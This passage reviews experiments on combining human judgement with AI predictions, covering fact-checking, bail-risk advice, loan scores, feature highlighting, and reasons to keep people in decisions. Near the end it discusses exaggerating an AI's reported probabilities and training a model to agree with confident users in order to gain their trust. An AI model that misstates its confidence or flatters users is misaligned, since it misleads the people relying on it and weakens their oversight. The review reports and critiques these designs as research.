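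In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%), but they did better than the AI where it was unsure and worse where it was confident. When it gave a probability of 0.5, they were right 62% of the time. When it gave less than 0.33 or more than 0.69, they would have done better by copying it. Plotted against the AI's probability, their accuracy formed an approximately convex curve.

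The researchers used this curve to predict the accuracy of five policies. They then tested all five on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under each policy.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI below 0.33 and above 0.69, people the rest | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI below about 0.39 and above 0.68, people the rest | Only that 57% of these statements are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
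| People decide every case | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide every case | One of three probabilities (0.24, 0.57 or 0.81) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide every case | Only that 65% of statements are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The most accurate policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and left the rest to people. It was right 1.6 percentage points more often than the AI alone. Showing people the AI's probability for the cases they decided added only 0.2 points, which was not significant. This is because the curve is almost flat between 0.33 and 0.69, so it makes little difference whether people see 0.4, 0.6 or neither. In the radiology experiment, seeing the AI's uncertain predictions made decisions worse.

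Automation also saved a lot of time. People spent an average of 45 seconds per statement when they decided every case with the AI's probability in view. If automated cases count as taking no time, the average fell to 20 seconds under the best policy and 16 under the version that showed no probability.

All five predictions were within 1.6 points of the results. Two of the differences were significant at the 5% level, but none were at the 1% level. The predictions were less accurate about how much it helps to show people the AI's probability when they decide every case. The curve implied a gain of 6.2 points, but the actual gain was about 3.5. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that statements that are easy for the AI are also easier for people, who therefore do better without the AI than the curve implies. This slightly violates their assumption, but it didn't change the ranking of the policies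 with and without automation.

Designers often use people's unaided accuracy to decide which cases to give them, which assumes that nothing the AI reports would change their answers. For the policy with three possible probabilities, this simpler method predicts 61% accuracy on statements in the lowest group and 74% in the highest. The curve's predictions of 73% and 79% were closer to the 73% and 78% that people achieved.

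Asking people for their opinions first and then combining them with the AI's predictions using a formula would not have helped much either. The best combination the researchers found was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for dividing up the cases.

### Did people stop trying?

People made less effort when the AI was confident, which economists call crowd-out. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 0.5. Across all statements, seeing the AI's probability reduced the time spent per statement from 48 seconds to 45. People also used outside sources slightly less often.

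People's reduced effort did little damage overall. Agarwal and colleagues estimate how often people would have been right using only their own evidence, and find that seeing the AI's probability lowered this rate by 0.1 points overall, and by 2.7 points where the AI's probability was below 0.25. Looking less carefully may be sensible if the AI is probably right, and much of the effort people saved would not have changed their answer.

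Predictions can crowd out more human effort in other settings. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment on recruiters by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which a more precise AI reduced effort by nearly 40% and led to worse decisions than a less precise one. A designer who assumed that recruiters would work equally hard with either AI would have wrongly chosen the more precise one.

### Overconfidence or distrust of the AI?

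People who do worse than a confident AI must be giving its prediction too little weight relative to their own evidence. This can happen because they underrate the AI, as the radiology experiment suggested, or because they overrate themselves, as the fact-checking experiment suggests.

Fact-checkers were overconfident: 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. To measure the effect of this overconfidence, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how good people's own evidence was, using answers from people who had not seen the AI's probability, and then inferred how people combined that evidence with the AI's. Correcting people's overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their underuse of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. Combining all the evidence correctly would raise it by 2.2.

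In the log-odds equation, the correct weight is 1 for both the AI's evidence and the person's own, if the evidence is independent. Fact-checkers gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own a weight of 1.6. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.87.

Suppose half of all statements are true, a person's own evidence about one statement favours "true" by 3 to 1, and the AI's separate evidence favours "false" by 4 to 1. The correct odds that the statement is true are 3 to 4, a probability of 0.43, so the person should answer "false".

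| Weights | Own evidence treated as | AI's evidence treated as | Final probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.43 |
| Fact-checkers' | 5.8 to 1 | 3.0 to 1 | 0.66 |
| Radiologists' | 2.6 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 0.64 |

Both sets of weights lead to the same wrong answer, so no one could tell from the verdicts alone which mistake a person had made. But the two mistakes need different remedies. The fact-checker needs to learn how often their own research misleads them, and teaching them more about the AI would do little good.

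Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals such as radiologists know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The radiologists and their AI looked at the same X-ray, which made it hard to know how much the AI's prediction added. The fact-checkers had evidence that overlapped little with the AI's, and they were told the right answer after every statement, so they could learn how good the AI was.

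Part of the disagreement could also come from how the researchers measured a person's own evidence. The radiology team used the probability that a radiologist gave without the AI, while the fact-checking team first corrected such probabilities for overconfidence. If someone says 0.9 in cases where they are right 75% of the time, they claim odds of 9 to 1 when their evidence supports only 3 to 1. If they then act on odds of 9 to 1, their evidence has a weight of 1 by the radiology team's measure but 2 by the fact-checking team's, because 9 is 3 squared.

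This probably isn't the whole explanation. When the radiology team corrected the radiologists' unaided probabilities, the weight on their own evidence fell to 0.62, whereas hidden overconfidence of this kind should have raised it above 1. The fact-checking estimate also has weaknesses, because the researchers didn't plan it before the experiment and it assumes that everyone combines evidence by the same rule. In the age experiment, by contrast, some people never changed their estimates and others changed them a lot.

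### What happens when the AI improves?

In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, and gave it web access. They used the curve from the first stage to predict how well people would do with Sol's probabilities for 5,000 of the statements, but ran no new experiment with people.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
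| AI decides every case | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide every case, with the AI's probability in view | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Gain from the best division of cases over the AI alone | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Share of cases that people decide under that division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, letting people make every decision would lower accuracy by more than three points. The best division of cases between people and Sol would give people roughly one case in seven, but it would be barely more accurate than leaving every case to Sol. In most of the cases given to people, Sol's probability is near 0.33 or 0.69, where people are only slightly more accurate than Sol.

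The prediction assumes that people would respond to a probability of 0.6 from Sol as they did to 0.6 from GPT-4o. It may overestimate how well people would do, because the few statements Sol still has trouble with are probably harder than the many GPT-4o had trouble with. The figures also understate Sol's accuracy. The researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors by hand, and in 12 of them the answer in the database was wrong or ambiguous.

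People are also unlikely to know anything about statements based on Wikipedia that a model with web access can't find. A social worker who has just spoken to a family is more likely to know something the model doesn't, and would keep that advantage over a better model unless that model also had access to the conversation.

### Advice only when it is likely to help

The policies above use only the AI's probability to decide what people see. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) also uses the person's first estimate. In its experiment, 1,096 online participants each assessed 50 past defendants, estimating the risk that each defendant would break the terms of their release. After each estimate, a second program, trained on 6,250 earlier estimates, predicted whether the risk algorithm was likely to be closer to the truth than the participant. Participants saw the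 algorithm's estimate and could revise their own only if the program predicted that it was.

Noti and Chen compared this with four alternatives, including perfect timing, which used the real outcomes and so serves only as an upper limit.

| When participants saw advice | Average squared error | Average weight on advice |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.281 | – |
| At random times | 0.245 | 0.77 |
| Always | 0.230 | 0.32 |
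| When the program expected it to help | 0.219 | 0.81 |
| Exactly when the algorithm was closer to the truth | 0.175 | 0.79 |

The program gave advice in 37% of cases and was right about whether to give it 74% of the time. Participants who received this selective advice did better than those who always received advice. Their squared error was higher than that of the algorithm alone (about 0.20), but their average unsquared error was lower.

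People followed advice much more closely when they didn't get it every time. Among those who received it at random, people who happened to get less of it gave it more weight, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. Scarcity alone isn't enough to improve decisions. The random group was less accurate than the group that always had advice, so the advice also has to come at the right times.

Selective advice also preserved more of people's own strengths. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped predicting zero too. People without advice predicted zero in 10.5% of cases and were more accurate than usual when they did. People given selective advice predicted zero about as often (11.0%) and were still more accurate than usual when they did. A doctor who sees an AI's prediction for every patient might similarly stop making judgements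 that the AI never makes, including good ones.

A court might still object to selective advice because it reduced one kind of error but increased another. Compared with constant advice, it reduced the share of harmless defendants whom participants rated as high risk from 38% to 23%. But among defendants who broke their release terms, the share whom participants had rated as low risk rose from 42% to 51%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad each error is.

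### Less detail, or different details

Showing less of a prediction can help someone who reasons badly, as Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) show in *Calibrated Coarsening*. It wouldn't help a correct reasoner, who could always ignore any detail they didn't need. Suppose half of all loans are repaid, and an AI gives one applicant a 0.55 chance of repaying and another 0.85. A loan officer reads both applications as evidence of 2 to 1 against repayment. With the exact scores, the officer declines the first applicant and approves the second. If the bank says only that both are "above 50%", and the average score of such applicants is 0.70, the officer approves both.

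If the AI has already used everything in the applications, the officer should follow the score and approve both applicants. But if the officer has evidence the AI didn't use, the first applicant has only a 38% chance of repaying, and the vaguer message has led the officer to approve that applicant by mistake. Hiding detail makes people follow the AI more, which helps only if they would otherwise depart from it too often.

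Dreyfuss and Hoong tested different ways of showing an AI's score to 150 loan officers and other lending professionals, who judged simplified versions of real applications. The professionals had no useful information beyond what the AI had used. Those who learned only whether the score was above or below 50% were right 4 percentage points more often than those who saw the exact score, and 6 points more often than those without AI. They were also about 7% faster than those who saw the exact score. Cutoffs of 30% and 70% worked less well, so the benefit didn't come simply from a shorter message.

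In the fact-checking experiment, where people did add information, replacing the exact probability with one of three values made no significant difference (72.5% against 72.3%). Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the best message for making people agree with the AI, whether or not this made them more accurate. It was a two-way message with a cutoff of about 0.52, much like the loan experiment's. The two studies therefore seem to disagree mainly because the loan specialists had no information to add. A bank with staff like that could also let the AI decide, unless the law or its own policy requires a person to decide.

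The best message may differ between people. Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that choosing a cutoff for each specialist based on that specialist's past decisions would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points. But in the fact-checking data, tailoring policies to people's effort, ability or overconfidence barely changed predicted accuracy.

An algorithm can also pick out a few facts about a case and leave the prediction to the person. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) gives the example of a hiring manager who can't read everything in an application. The manager can combine a few facts with private information more easily than a finished prediction, because the manager can see what each fact refers to and check it. Participants in the demand experiments benefited from knowing which inputs an algorithm used, but the manager would see the facts themselves.

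People may draw conclusions from the facts an algorithm leaves out. A "sophisticated" reader considers why the algorithm chose the facts it shows, while a "naive" reader takes them at face value and assumes that everything else is typical. Guo and Spiess prove that a selection designed for sophisticated readers can badly mislead naive ones, and that finding the best selection for sophisticated readers can require an impractical amount of computation. They recommend designing for naive readers.

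They tested this with a simulated reader, using data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the reader's loss by more than half compared with showing the same facts every time, and it also did better than showing all 43. A fact that usually goes with a high price can mislead about a particular house, and the algorithm could leave it out. But an algorithm can only do this if it can already predict the price fairly well, and a person who knew that it was withholding facts might reasonably want to see the rest.

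### Planning for the person's response

If people give an AI too little weight, exaggerating its predictions could improve their judgements until they learn what the exaggerated numbers mean. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best exaggeration for their fact-checkers, which would report certainty that a statement was true whenever the AI's real probability was at least 0.75. If people went on responding as before, accuracy would rise to 74.7%. Once they learned what the numbers meant, it would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% expected from honest probabilities, because the exaggeration would then only hide the difference between 0.75 and 0.99.

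Recommendations can instead focus on the cases where people will follow them. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024), 1,083 online participants each made 25 hiring decisions. Participants knew which job each imaginary applicant wanted, while the algorithm's only input was the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, compared with 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. Someone using either piece of information perfectly would get 76% of decisions right.

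An ordinary algorithm recommended hiring a personality type if at least half of its applicants were good. Participants who saw these recommendations were right 76.2% of the time, compared with 69.5% for those who saw none. Another version left engineers out of its calculations because it assumed people would hire them whatever it advised. It therefore recommended against one type that looked good only because it included many engineers. Following this advice every time would give worse results than following the ordinary algorithm's, but participants who received it were right 81.6% of the time. They usually hired the engineers anyway and followed the advice more often for everyone else.

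A third version also gave no prediction for some applicants. It was the best version in theory, and a perfect reasoner using it would have made only one mistake in 25 decisions. But participants using it were right 80.1% of the time, no more often than with the simpler version. About 35% of those who began the survey were excluded because they failed questions about the task. Among those who took part, the benefits were clear only for people who also understood their own algorithm. Few workplaces could describe so exactly what the person knows and what the algorithm doesn't.

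In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) address a different response, where people lose trust in an AI that contradicts them when they feel sure. They train one model to agree with people where people are confident and another to be accurate where people are unsure. The person sees the answer from whichever model is more confident in each case. In a test with photographs of dog breeds and everyday objects, team accuracy was 75.1% with this method and 69.1% with a standard model. People alone scored 65.1%.

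Real people may well gain less. The final decisions came from a simulation that assumed people trust an AI more if it agrees with their confident opinions, and the design takes advantage of that assumed tendency. The pair of models was also more accurate alone than the standard model (82.6% compared with 69.9%), so much of the gain may come from better advice. On these figures, the pair alone would beat the team by more than seven percentage points.

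An AI that agrees with confident people also misses the cases where advice can help most, since people in the age experiment had the most to gain when the AI contradicted a confident belief. If a model has learned to repeat what people think, its agreement is not evidence that they are right.

### Reasons to keep a person in the decision

On accuracy alone, the estimate for Sol would be a strong argument for fully automating fact-checking, but Agarwal and colleagues note that society may prefer people to make the final decision in many settings, possibly including this one. Dreyfuss and Hoong add legal reasons for keeping people involved: doctors remain liable for their decisions, employers want to reduce the risk of discrimination lawsuits, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight. The person may also have information that the AI can't access.

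A person may also be fairer than the algorithm. In Noti and Chen's experiment, the risk algorithm alone had the largest gap between its errors for Black and white defendants, although it didn't use race as an input. People without advice had the smallest gap. People who received selective advice fell in between, gaining some of the algorithm's accuracy but also some of its disparity.

Guo and Spiess give preferences as another reason to show people relevant facts instead of a recommendation. A hiring manager may care about things that an algorithm's designer didn't think to include. The manager can take these into account when reading a list of facts, but a recommendation to hire or reject leaves them out.

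If a person must decide every case for any of these reasons, the fact-checking results favour showing them the prediction. People who saw it were right about 3.5 percentage points more often than those who didn't, and showing one of three values worked as well as showing the exact probability. The only advantage of withholding predictions in that experiment was that it saved effort on the cases the AI left to people, where predictions added almost nothing.

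But a person assigned to catch errors may not look for them. Gérard Cachon, an operations professor at Wharton, argues in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* that workers have less reason to check an AI's output carefully as the AI improves, because they are less likely to find an error. If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, a bonus for each error found has to be ten times as large to make the same effort worthwhile. According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, also from Wharton Human AI Research, a company may then rationally delay adopting a better AI, accept its occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people alert.

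Cachon recommends making checks quicker and easier. Another suggestion in the same discussion is to take the AI away occasionally to maintain people's skills, since a radiologist who no longer reads X-rays unaided may not be able to step in when the AI fails.
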